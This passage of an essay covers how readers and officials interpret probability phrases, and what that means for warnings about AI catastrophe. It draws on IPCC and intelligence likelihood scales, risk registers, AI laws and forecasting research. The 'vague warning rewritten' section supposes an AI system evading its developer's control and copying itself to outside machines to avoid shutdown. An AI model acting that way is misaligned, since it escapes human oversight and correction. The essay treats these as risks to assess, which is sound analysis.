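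*Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, Por and Broomell, 2012) found that people's interpretations of probability words varied with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change, but that adding numbers helped whatever their views. The improvement was modest. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues) reports that 21% of best estimates in the Budescu experiment fell within the official range when readers had no key, 19% when they had a separate key and 30% when the numbers were in the sentence.

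People tend to read probability words as closer to 50% than the writer intended, and this is among the best-replicated results in this research. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, the public read the IPCC's phrases this way. Putting the numbers in the sentence raised the rate of agreement from 27% to 40%. Wintle and colleagues note that people who had only a link to the key opened it about one time in eight.

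In 2019 Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 924 people, mostly Australians, using the scale that American intelligence agencies now use. They scored each person's range by dividing its overlap with the official range by the total span of the two. For example, if someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15% and the official range was 5% to 20%, the overlap would be 10 points out of 19, a score of 53%. The average score was 32% with no key, 39% with a key that readers could click on and 66% with the numbers in the sentence. Even without a key, people's best estimates matched this scale 59% of the time, far more often than they had matched the IPCC's. Some of the difference is probably because the IPCC's ranges overlap and lie nearer 0% and 100%.

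A numeric range may communicate a probability as well on its own as it does alongside a word. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 people in Canada and the United States an invented intelligence forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. Some read that it was "likely" or "unlikely" that half of them would survive or, in other versions, die. Others read the same word followed by NATO's range for it, which is 60% to 90% for "likely" and 10% to 40% for "unlikely". A third group saw only the range. Among people who had seen NATO's full key beforehand, 40% of those given only the word gave a best estimate inside the range, compared with 69% of those given the word and the range and 69% of those given only the range. In both groups shown the range, nearly a third of people still gave a best estimate outside it.

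About 23% of people who saw only words answered exactly 50%, compared with 6% of those who saw both words and numbers and 3% of those who saw only numbers. As a result, the median readings of "likely" and "unlikely" were almost the same. About one in nine people in the words-only group gave a best estimate within a point of 50%, with lowest and highest estimates that were almost identical. Mandel and Irwin suspect that some people cannot easily turn a word into a number. Others may have used 50% to mean "I don't know". Anyone who asked the public what probability "not zero" suggests would have to watch for this, because a person who answers 50% might not think disaster is as likely as not.

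Another remedy is to change the official ranges to match how readers interpret the phrases. Ho, Budescu and colleagues, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, collected Americans' interpretations of four IPCC phrases and set the boundary between two phrases at the point where one began to fit better than the other. In one version, "very likely" started at 75% instead of 90%, and "very unlikely" ended at 15% instead of 10%. They then tested the new ranges against British and Australian readers' interpretations of the IPCC's sentences. Between 41% and 50% of the readers' best estimates fell inside the new ranges, compared with about 26% for the IPCC's ranges.

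Some of this gain is automatic, because the new ranges cover the whole scale, while the IPCC's ranges for those four phrases leave out the middle third, where many of the answers fell. A second test, on intelligence analysts, produced a larger gain. Agreement was 79% for the better of the two new scales, compared with 53% for the official American scale and 56% for the British one. But this test used only 34 Canadian analysts to set the ranges and 27 British analysts to check them. The method also helps little with rare disasters. If "very unlikely" covers everything from zero to 15%, readers can understand the phrase exactly as intended and still not know whether the risk is one in ten or one in a million.

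### When the outcome is terrible

None of these experiments covered human extinction, and apart from Wark's 63 officials, hardly any participants made policy. Most were students, patients or members of the public, and they read about heatwaves, side effects or wars. Their answers may not be a good guide to how a senator interprets the claim that AI poses a "meaningful risk" of catastrophe. But some experiments have varied how bad the outcome is, which makes them more relevant to the AI debate.

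People tend to read the same word as a higher probability when the outcome is more severe. Ulmer and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants thought "possible" meant a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. One explanation is that doctors soften bad news out of tact, so a patient who hears that deafness is "possible" may assume that the real odds are worse. Listeners might likewise assume that a risk is higher than it sounds when an AI executive talks about the dangers of the company's own product. They might assume it is lower if they suspect the speaker of seeking attention or money.

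Listeners take a probability phrase to mean a lower probability when it describes a rare kind of event. The worst events are usually rare, so researchers had to hold rarity constant to isolate the effect of severity. Nobody can do that for extinction, which has no known frequency, so it is unclear whether severity or rarity would affect listeners' interpretations more.

Severity also affects speakers. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* reports two studies of weather forecasters in Southeast Asia. The World Meteorological Organization's guidelines treat the likelihood of bad weather and the severity of its impact as separate judgments, but most of the forecasters chose higher likelihood categories when the impact was worse. The direct effect did not appear in Malaysia or the Philippines, possibly because the survey was not in the participants' first language. Experiments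 since 1990 support the direction of the severity effect, but they do not give an effect size that could be generalized from deafness or storms to human extinction.

Research on medicines gives firmer figures for a related mistake, overestimating risks that are described in words. *Words or numbers?*, a meta-analysis of 10 studies, found that people gave higher estimates of how often a drug's side effects occur when they read words instead of numbers. The difference was about 10 percentage points for "rare" side effects and 35 for "common" ones. On drug labels, "common" can mean that a side effect affects at most one patient in ten. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found that people took "rare" to mean 10% on average, though their answers varied widely. If the same happens with AI, an expert who thinks the risk is one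 in 1,000 and calls it "rare" could lead the public to estimate a risk 100 times as high.

### "A small chance" and "unlikely"

"There is a small chance of disaster" and "disaster is unlikely" can express the same probability, but the first draws attention to the disaster happening and the second to it not happening. Psychologists call this property directionality, and it can strongly affect decisions. In one experiment that Wintle and colleagues describe, nearly three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would work as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", even though a control group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun repeatedly showed such effects from the 1990s on, and several other teams have since found that phrases like "unlikely" lead to more pessimistic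 decisions than the equivalent numbers.

"Not zero" presumably draws attention to the possibility of a disaster, since it denies that the disaster is impossible, whereas "very unlikely" draws attention to the chance that it won't happen. If two experts both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%, one could call it "not zero" and the other "very unlikely", and they could leave their audiences with opposite impressions without either saying anything false.

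"Unlikely" can suggest that something will never happen. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, which advises European food safety assessors, cites research in which people mostly linked "unlikely" and "improbable" with outcomes that had not occurred. When asked for an improbable exam grade, for example, they chose one that no student had received. Adding a number after the word, as in "unlikely (20% chance)", did not prevent this, but putting the number first did. By contrast, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that people use "can" for the most extreme result that did occur. If batteries in a test last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people say that a battery "can" last 3.5 hours.

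These findings look inconsistent with the IPCC experiments, in which readers thought "very unlikely" events were more probable than the IPCC meant, but the tasks were different. People asked for a number tend to choose one nearer the middle of the scale, while people asked for an example of something unlikely think of things that don't happen. A politician who hears that an AI takeover is "very unlikely" isn't being asked for a number, so may well treat it as something that won't happen and stop thinking about it.

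### Strong feelings and small probabilities

A frightening outcome can also make people less sensitive to its probability, whether it is given in words or in numbers. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this probability neglect. In a 2001 experiment, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked students how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. For the loss of $20, the median answer rose from $1 when the risk was 1% to $18 when it was 99%. For the shock, it rose only from $7 to $10.

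That effect is large, but researchers disagree about its cause. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov argued in 2010 that people find it easy to multiply a probability by a sum of money and hard to multiply it by a shock, regardless of how they feel about either. Both this explanation and the one based on strong feelings suggest that people would find it hard to multiply a probability by extinction. If people do neglect the odds, the public may react much the same whether an expert says 1% or 10%. People who find the idea ridiculous could also neglect the odds, since contempt is a strong feeling too.

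People can be insensitive to small probabilities even when there is nothing to fear. In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) gave 200 British participants a series of lottery tickets that would each pay 200 pence or nothing. Participants stated the lowest price at which they would sell each ticket. Some saw the chance of winning as a number and others as an IPCC phrase. Those who saw numbers asked for about 75 pence for a ticket with a 1% chance of winning, which was worth 2 pence on average, and 173 pence for one with a 99% chance.

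Bodenberger and Thommes mainly wanted to know whether words change decisions even when people interpret them correctly. People who read that a win was "likely" asked for 140 pence on average, and those who read "75%" asked for 154. When the researchers limited the comparison to people who took "likely" to mean about 75%, and adjusted for age and other differences, the gap was about 23 pence. It was about 14 pence for even chances, and there was no clear difference at 1%, 25% or 99%. The researchers attribute the gaps to ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets with unknown odds. Someone who correctly guesses that "likely" means 75% still can't be sure the guess is right.

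The evidence for this is fairly weak. Only 51 people were in the group that saw numbers, and none of the differences were statistically significant at the usual 5% level before the adjustments. The tickets also offered a chance of winning something, while a warning about AI concerns what most people consider a small chance of losing everything. At low probabilities, the experiment found no reliable difference between words and numbers, so it gives little reason to think that replacing "not zero" with "1%" would make people more or less cautious.

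### How language models read the words

People increasingly read probability words in chatbots' answers, and ask chatbots what other people mean by them. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic tested 19 language models on 11 expressions in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (August 2026). They asked each model ten times to give each expression a number from 0 to 100, and compared the results with the human averages from Mosteller and Youtz.

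The models put the expressions in the same order as people do and almost exactly matched the human figures for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave higher figures than people do for the other expressions. The gap was widest for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people, and the models' figures also differed most from one another for that word. Several of the strongest models gave nearly constant answers for other expressions, but their figures for "possible" varied much more when the researchers asked them to explain their reasoning. The models may have inflated negative words such as "unlikely" more than positive ones, but the difference was only about two points and Petridis and colleagues do not consider it established.

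Another test measured the models' consistency. Each model had to choose a word for a given probability and later, in a separate query, turn that word back into a number. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and more than 25 points for four of the weaker models, which would have done better by answering 50 every time.

If a model attaches a higher probability to "unlikely" than its users do, they will underestimate the risks it describes with that word. How often this happens in practice is uncertain. The researchers used one form of instruction, gave the words without context and relied on human figures that are more than 35 years old. They also cite earlier work in which models read the same phrase as a higher probability when it was attached to a statement the models treated as true. This bias was much larger in the models than in people. Still, an aide who asked one of these models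 to turn a "possible" loss of control over AI into a percentage might well get about 50% and put that number in a briefing, although no expert had estimated it.

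## How governments put likelihood into words

After American intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons programmes, a commission told them in March 2005 to develop routine ways of quantifying uncertainty. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates, soon began including a text box headed "What We Mean When We Say". *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reproduces the box, which defined two kinds of wording similar to calling a risk non-zero. A term such as "might" meant that analysts could not assess the likelihood, generally because information was missing or fragmentary. "We cannot rule out" meant that they thought an event unlikely or remote, but serious enough to mention.

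"Not zero" can have either of these two meanings. Ibrahim said that anything beyond "not zero" would be a guess, so hers was a "might" statement. LeCun does have a view about the odds, since he considers doom much less likely than nuclear war. If he thought the danger worth mentioning in an intelligence report, he would need to use "cannot rule out". Neither "might" nor "cannot rule out" is among the likelihood terms that the agencies have had to use since 2015.

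### Three official scales

Those terms come from Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It divides likelihood into seven bands and gives two equivalent phrases for each. For a probability of 1% to 5%, for example, analysts can write "almost no chance" or "remote". ODNI strongly discourages analysts from mixing the two sets of phrases and requires a disclaimer from those who do.

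Later amendments gave more independence to the official who handles analysts' complaints about bias and required annual training in the standards, but did not change the bands. FAS's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, shows no replacement for the directive. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Sustaining Decision Advantage* treats the directive as the current standard but calls for it to be modernised, arguing that it was written for a world where information was scarce and secret.

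British analysts use a "probability yardstick", which appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The IPCC scale, which readers in the climate experiments often misread, comes from the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). In the table, each column runs from least to most likely, and phrases in the same row can cover different probabilities.

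| United States (ICD 203) | United Kingdom | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% |
| Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, about 10–20% | Very unlikely, 0–10% |
| Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, about 25–35% | Unlikely, 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, about 40% to below 50% | About as likely as not, 33–66% |
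| Likely, 55–80% | Likely or probable, about 55–75% | Likely, 66–100% |
| Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, about 80–90% | Very likely, 90–100% |
| Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, about 95% to below 100% | Virtually certain, 99–100% |

An American intelligence analyst would call an event with a 15% chance "very unlikely", a British one would call it "highly unlikely", and the IPCC would call it only "unlikely". The British phrase "realistic possibility" is easy to misunderstand. A newspaper reader who saw it in a warning about AI might think it meant a few per cent, but British intelligence analysts use it for events that are nearly as likely as not.

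The boundaries between terms differ from scale to scale. The American bands meet at their ends, so an event with a 20% chance could be either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The IPCC's bands are nested, so anything "very unlikely" is also "unlikely". The British scale has gaps, such as the one between 5% and 10%, perhaps because its designers expected analysts to round to the nearest five points. In *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami (2018) criticised an older British scale because gaps like these could lead analysts to distort their judgments to fit. She also objected that the American bands vary in width from about 5 to 25 points, which makes analysts less precise in some parts of the scale than in others.

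The scales also differ in their lower limits. The IPCC's lowest band includes zero, the American scale starts at 1%, and the British "remote chance" covers probabilities above zero up to about 5%. "Remote chance" is therefore the nearest official equivalent of "not zero", but it has an upper limit. Hubinger, who puts the risk of extinction above 10%, could truthfully call it "not zero" but not "a remote chance".

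### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Analytic confidence is a judgment of how good the evidence behind a likelihood is. A person about to toss a fair coin gives heads a probability of 50%, and might give the same probability to the home side in a match between two unfamiliar football teams. The evidence behind the first estimate is much better, and a single news item about an injured striker could change the second.

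ICD 203 requires analysts to explain both how likely they think an event is and how confident they are in that judgment. Their confidence may depend on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well they understand the subject. Analysts must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader of "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" might remember "high" and "attack". British analysts rate their confidence high, moderate or low after considering their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They also explain what could raise their confidence, so a minister knows what further information to ask for.

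The IPCC has five levels of confidence, based on the evidence and on how far experts agree about it. Its guidance differs most from the American standard when both are poor. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments for fear of being wrong, so they can give a likelihood and add that their confidence in it is low. Mastrandrea and colleagues generally want IPCC authors to state a likelihood only when confidence is high or very high. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should say only that. They are also forbidden to use "about as likely as not" to mean that they do not know, which is sensible because many people in experiments answer 50% when they have no idea.

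Under the IPCC's rules, an assessment of AI takeover would probably read "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no likelihood, much as Ibrahim declined to guess. The American approach would allow Christiano's coin-flip estimate, labelled as low confidence. This gives officials a number to plan with, but people may repeat it without the caveat. The IPCC's approach prevents that but leaves readers to supply their own number.

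Likelihood and confidence are difficult to keep apart in practice. The *Summary for Policymakers* of the IPCC's 2021 report, by Allan, Arias and colleagues, called it "virtually certain" that hot extremes had become more frequent over most land since the 1950s, and in the same sentence expressed "high confidence" that human-induced climate change was the main cause. ICD 203 would have required two sentences, even though the two terms apply to different claims. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three special reports that the IPCC published in 2018 and 2019, notes earlier criticism that IPCC authors had applied the framework inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales were unclear.

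### The 1976 experiment with percentages

In the 1970s, senior Pentagon officials, most persistently Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Ellsworth, complained about intelligence reports containing phrases like "hostilities possibly will". Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who became director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) in 1976, wondered why his analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters did. The agency began a trial in January of that year. According to Marchio, analysts put a percentage beside a judgment to show how probable it was, and a letter, A, B or C, to show their confidence in the source material.

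At the end of the trial, the DIA surveyed 750 readers of one of its report series, and 128 replied. Most liked the percentages, which they felt made the agency's judgments more credible, but few liked the letters. In July 1976 the DIA extended the percentages to all major judgments in that series and dropped the letters. Current American and British standards do roughly the reverse, keeping a confidence rating but usually expressing likelihood in words.

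The survey is weak evidence that the percentages worked. Only 17% of the readers answered, and those who did may have been the keenest. They also said the numbers increased their trust, which would be a benefit only if the judgments were reliable. Don Mathis, an analyst who wrote some of the reports, recalled that the agency did not consistently track their accuracy. Without such a record, nobody could tell whether events that the DIA put at 70% happened about 70% of the time.

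The practice lasted until at least August 1977, and probably for another two years in some form. Marchio has found no definitive explanation of why it ended, but he thinks the departure of its patrons, Ellsworth in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later, was among the most important reasons. Demand elsewhere was modest. An April 1977 study based on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence found little concern about the usual practice of expressing probabilities in words, and none of those interviewed cited the numerical experiments as a model. Readers in a Pentagon office for international security affairs were keener, and in 1978 they singled out the DIA's figures for praise.

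Some of the analysts who took part warned that percentages could suggest more precision than a "hunch" deserved. Dhami reports that Canadian analysts decades later also feared giving a false sense of precision, found it hard to calculate a number for events that were uncertain because of missing knowledge, and worried that managers would use the numbers to grade them. The British government also cites false precision as a reason for using words. An analyst can guard against it by giving a range instead of a point estimate. The fear of being graded is understandable, but being able to grade analysts is a reason for readers to want numbers.

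Dhami describes a study of 379 declassified American intelligence estimates from 1964 to 1994. Only 4% expressed uncertainty in numbers, and 18% did not assess the uncertainty of the forecast outcome at all. In another study, 119 CIA analysts together listed 170 phrases they used for likelihood.

### Small probabilities and long periods

Under ICD 203, American analysts should pay particular attention to alternative possibilities when an improbable event could have grave results. But the directive's scale has no word for a probability below 1%, so it covers neither one in a thousand nor one in a million, although the first implies an expected loss a thousand times larger for the same event. British analysts would call either probability a "remote chance", and the IPCC would call either "exceptionally unlikely".

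This hardly matters for most intelligence questions, because few ministers would act differently if the chance of a coup were 0.1% instead of 1%, and few analysts could tell the two apart. The difference matters when the harm would be enormous and a government has to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

Mastrandrea and colleagues encouraged authors to describe very unlikely outcomes, using numbers where possible and words otherwise. In its 2021 report, the IPCC used the term "low-likelihood, high-impact" for outcomes whose probability is "low or not well known". This grouping is odd, because a probability that is not well known could turn out to be high. The IPCC also makes non-zero claims. Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A* quotes the report's statement that abrupt changes and tipping points, such as rapid melting of Antarctic ice, "cannot be ruled out".

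Likelihood terms also mean little without a period. If p is the probability of a disaster in one year, and it stays the same each year regardless of what happened before, the probability of at least one disaster in n years is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 10% chance of happening over ten years (1 − 0.99^10). At 5% a year, the ten-year chance is about 40%. An event that has "almost no chance" of happening in any given year on the American scale can therefore be "very unlikely" or "unlikely" over a decade. A 10% chance over ten years corresponds to about 1.05% a year, so someone who took the bottom of Hubinger's range could follow the directive and tell Congress either that extinction was "very unlikely" within a decade or that it had "almost no chance" of happening in any one year.

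The formula suits floods better than AI. It assumes that the risk in each year is independent of what happened in earlier years, whereas much of the uncertainty about AI is about one fact, whether capable systems would try to take control. Suppose there is a 5% chance that they would, and that if so, disaster would come in the first year. A safe first year would then show that they would not, so the probability of disaster over ten years is still 5%, rather than the 40% the formula gives. The yearly risk could also rise as systems become more capable or fall as safeguards improve. ICD 203 directs analysts to address an event's timing as well as its likelihood, and for AI that means giving the probability of the event by a certain date, rather than a yearly rate for the reader to compound.

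### Risk registers and matrices

Governments use a finer scale when they plan for emergencies. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published a document explaining which risks qualify for Britain's National Security Risk Assessment, the internal assessment behind its public National Risk Register. A risk generally needed evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. For attacks, officials could instead rely on credible evidence that someone had the intent and the capability, and that the country was vulnerable. A risk could therefore be several thousand times more likely than the 1 in 100,000 minimum and still be a "remote chance" to the same government's intelligence analysts.

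AI takeover fits neither test well. No set of past cases can show whether its probability is above or below 1 in 100,000. The test for attacks needs no probability, but it was designed for human attackers. To apply it to AI systems, officials would have to decide whether those systems had the required intent, a point on which worried researchers and sceptics disagree.

The government's 2023 National Risk Register listed AI among its "chronic" risks, meaning long-term challenges rather than sudden emergencies. It plotted the emergencies on a grid of likelihood against impact but left the chronic risks off, and in 2025 the government moved them to a separate publication. Officials therefore did not have to come up with a likelihood for AI, but readers could not compare the danger from AI with that from a pandemic.

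Such a grid is called a risk matrix, and putting AI on one might not have helped much. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. Suppose a simple matrix divides probability at 50% and harm at 500 deaths. It rates a risk "low" if it falls below both thresholds and "medium" if it exceeds just one. A risk with a 10% chance of killing 650 people has an expected loss of 65 lives, and one with a 40% chance of killing 350 people has an expected loss of 140. The matrix rates the first "medium" and the second "low", although the second has more than twice the expected loss. Cox found that when rarer risks tend to be more harmful, as they often are, a matrix can rank risks less accurately than chance would.

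Adding cells to the matrix reduces this problem but does not remove it, and extinction creates another. The British register's top category for deaths starts at about 1,000 and has no upper limit. A one in 1,000 chance of killing 2,000 people would share a cell with a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, though the expected number of deaths is 2 in the first case and about 8 million in the second. For floods and epidemics, an emergency planner could fairly reply that the matrix is for deciding which plans to write, and that hospitals would prepare in much the same way for any disaster beyond a certain size. But the matrix doesn't help a government decide how much to spend on preventing a disaster that no hospital could respond to.

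### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest thing to an IPCC report on AI. An independent team writes it with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. In the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain that governments asked for the report so that institutions could act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of the risks. But they cannot say how likely the most disputed risk, loss of control, is. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the team cautions that experts' views on its likelihood "vary widely".

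That is more informative than "not zero", because it shows policymakers that the number is missing because experts disagree, not because of an oversight. But it doesn't show whether the experts are divided between 1% and 5% or between one in a million and 50%. The executive summary similarly calls it plausible that progress in AI capabilities up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically, without ranking the three by likelihood. This edition does draw on forecasting research to make its scenarios more specific. A government could at least check a policy against each scenario, but would not know which one to spend most on.

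Bengio and colleagues also describe companies acting without a probability. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because tests "could not rule out" that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Here the phrase means that the tests failed to show the models were safe, whereas in the old American text box it referred to an event that analysts thought improbable. The danger from the models might be small or large. The companies did not have to know which, because the safeguards were a small burden compared with the harm they might prevent. Acting without knowing the size of the danger would be much harder to defend if the only available precaution were to stop building models.

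The authors call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, from July 2026, similarly warns that governments that wait for clear evidence may lose their chance to act.

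### Legal wording without a probability

Legislators have mostly dealt with this dilemma by using adjectives. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models, will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Such an incident could involve a model escaping its developer's control or giving expert help with a biological weapon. Legislators quantified the harm but did not define "foreseeable" or "material".

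Large developers are the first to interpret the law, because they have to publish how they assess and limit such risks. The state's attorney general can then sue a company for breaking the law, and a judge decides whether the attorney general has read it correctly.

The law also forbids developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This gives executives a reason to prefer vague language. A company that publicly puts a risk at 0.1% could face awkward questions if its internal documents put it at 5%. "Not zero" would fit both figures, though a court might still find it misleading.

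New York's legislators used the word "unreasonable" instead. The version of the RAISE Act that they passed in June 2025 banned developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Under the original wording, a court would have had to decide more, because a judge can find a risk foreseeable without deciding how large it is, but can hardly call it unreasonable without some idea of its size and of what the precautions would have cost.

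American judges have faced this question before. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand considered the case of a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. He reasoned that an owner is negligent for not taking a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in 1988 in *Basic v. Levinson*, a case about what companies must tell investors, when it held that whether a possible merger is "material" depends on both its probability and its size. Courts may interpret the AI laws differently, but these precedents suggest that a legislature that omits the probability may only be leaving judges to decide it.

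The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including those that arise from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety or society as a whole. To decide which models these duties cover, the Act uses a quantity that engineers can measure, and presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

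In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that fills in some of the Act's details. Companies that sign it promise to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and to set criteria for which levels are acceptable. They may give their estimates in numbers or in words, so a company could comply by calling a risk "unlikely" without adopting an existing scale. The Commission's AI Office supervises the companies, and the Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final ruling on what the Act means.

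The proposals made in Congress after the warnings of September 2026 used a different kind of test. As their sponsors described them, Lieu's bill would require a kill switch and Sanders's would ban superintelligence. A judge would have to decide whether a system had a kill switch or was superintelligent, rather than how probable a disaster was. Legislators would still have to judge that probability before voting, and courts would have to interpret "superintelligence", which may be no easier than interpreting "unreasonable".

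Vague wording has advantages. Legislators can pass a law without agreeing on a number, and "foreseeable" can cover dangers that nobody had thought of when they wrote it. As evidence accumulates, developers have to do more to comply with the same words. But companies can't be sure in advance what the law requires, and courts have no close precedents because there is no AI catastrophe on record. Hindsight adds to the uncertainty, because almost any disaster looks foreseeable once it has happened. Cautious companies might abandon useful work, and bolder ones might bet that a regulator could never prove its case before a disaster. Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by publishing worked examples of risks they would and would not consider material.

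### A vague warning rewritten

Christiano's warning of "a meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" contains an event, a period and a likelihood, none of them precise. An intelligence analyst who shared his concern might write something like this:

> It is very unlikely (5–20%) that, before 1 January 2030, an AI system will operate against its developer's instructions for at least 30 days on computers from which no company or government can remove it, and will cause at least 1,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage. This estimate assumes that governments do not halt the development of more capable systems. We have low confidence in this judgment because no such event has occurred, the evidence comes mainly from tests and brief break-ins, and specialists disagree about whether more capable systems would resist removal. We would raise the estimate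 if agents in tests began copying themselves to outside machines to avoid shutdown, and lower it if a year of tests designed to provoke such behaviour in stronger models produced none.

The band is invented for the example, and Christiano's own figure may well be higher. Putting percentages beside the words follows the experiments on readers more than the directive, which discourages mixing its sets of terms. Because an irreversible loss of control might leave nobody able to grade the forecast, the analyst has also replaced it with a smaller disaster that people could recognise and count. This makes the warning easier to check but further from what Christiano fears.

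Readers can now say exactly what they dispute. A sceptic might accept the event and the deadline but put the probability at one in 10,000. The sceptic would have to write that number, because the American scale has no phrase for a probability that low. An official with no view of the odds could replace "it is very unlikely" with the old "might", delete the percentages, and keep the event, the deadline, the reasons for low confidence and the indicators.

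## What numerical forecasts add, and why critics reject them

In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, to assess a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. Among themselves they put the chance of success at about 30%, but they told the president that the plan had "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote their report, expected readers to take that as "not too good". Kennedy took it as encouragement, and the invasion failed. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the story to show how a vague phrase can mislead. Writing "30%" would have told Kennedy what the chiefs thought, though it would not have made their judgment any better.

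Numbers also make it easier to follow a changing risk. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the combined estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. When President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility" in late January, using one of the phrases that Kent had wanted to ban, people could not tell from his wording whether the risk was growing.

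Numerical forecasts can also expose contradictions. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that blacks out the United States for a day at 1%. She adds that after such an attack she would raise the chance of catastrophe to one in 1,000. These figures are inconsistent, because the chance of an attack followed by a catastrophe would be 1% of one in 1,000, or one in 100,000, which is ten times her total for catastrophe. Her position would sound reasonable if she said only that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, that an attack is unlikely, and that an attack would make her more worried about a catastrophe.

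### What rounding costs

Forecasters can also score numerical forecasts once they know what happened. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance scores 0.4², or 0.16, if it happens and 0.6², or 0.36, if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A single score is weak evidence of skill because luck affects it so much. With hundreds of forecasts, researchers can check calibration, meaning how well a person's probabilities match how often the events happen.

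Friedman, Baker and colleagues used Brier scores to measure how much accuracy forecasts lose when words replace numbers. Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. The 1,832 participants made 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of the verbal category it fell into and scored it again. The table gives the average increase in error, including for "superforecasters", the most accurate 2% of participants each year.

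| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The seven terms of ICD 203 | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three levels, such as low, moderate and high | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two levels, as when analysts write only "we judge" | 31.4% | 562% |

The superforecasters' percentage losses look dramatic partly because their original errors were so small, and their median losses were much lower. For everyone else, the official American terms reduced accuracy by less than 1%. A scale with seven defined terms therefore kept nearly all of ordinary forecasters' accuracy, and most of the loss came from having only two or three categories. "Not zero" leaves one category. If every forecast became 50%, the midpoint of that category, the score on every question would be 0.25, about 60% worse than the participants' average of 0.153. Few listeners would take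 "not zero" to mean 50% on every subject, but they would have to get a better figure elsewhere.

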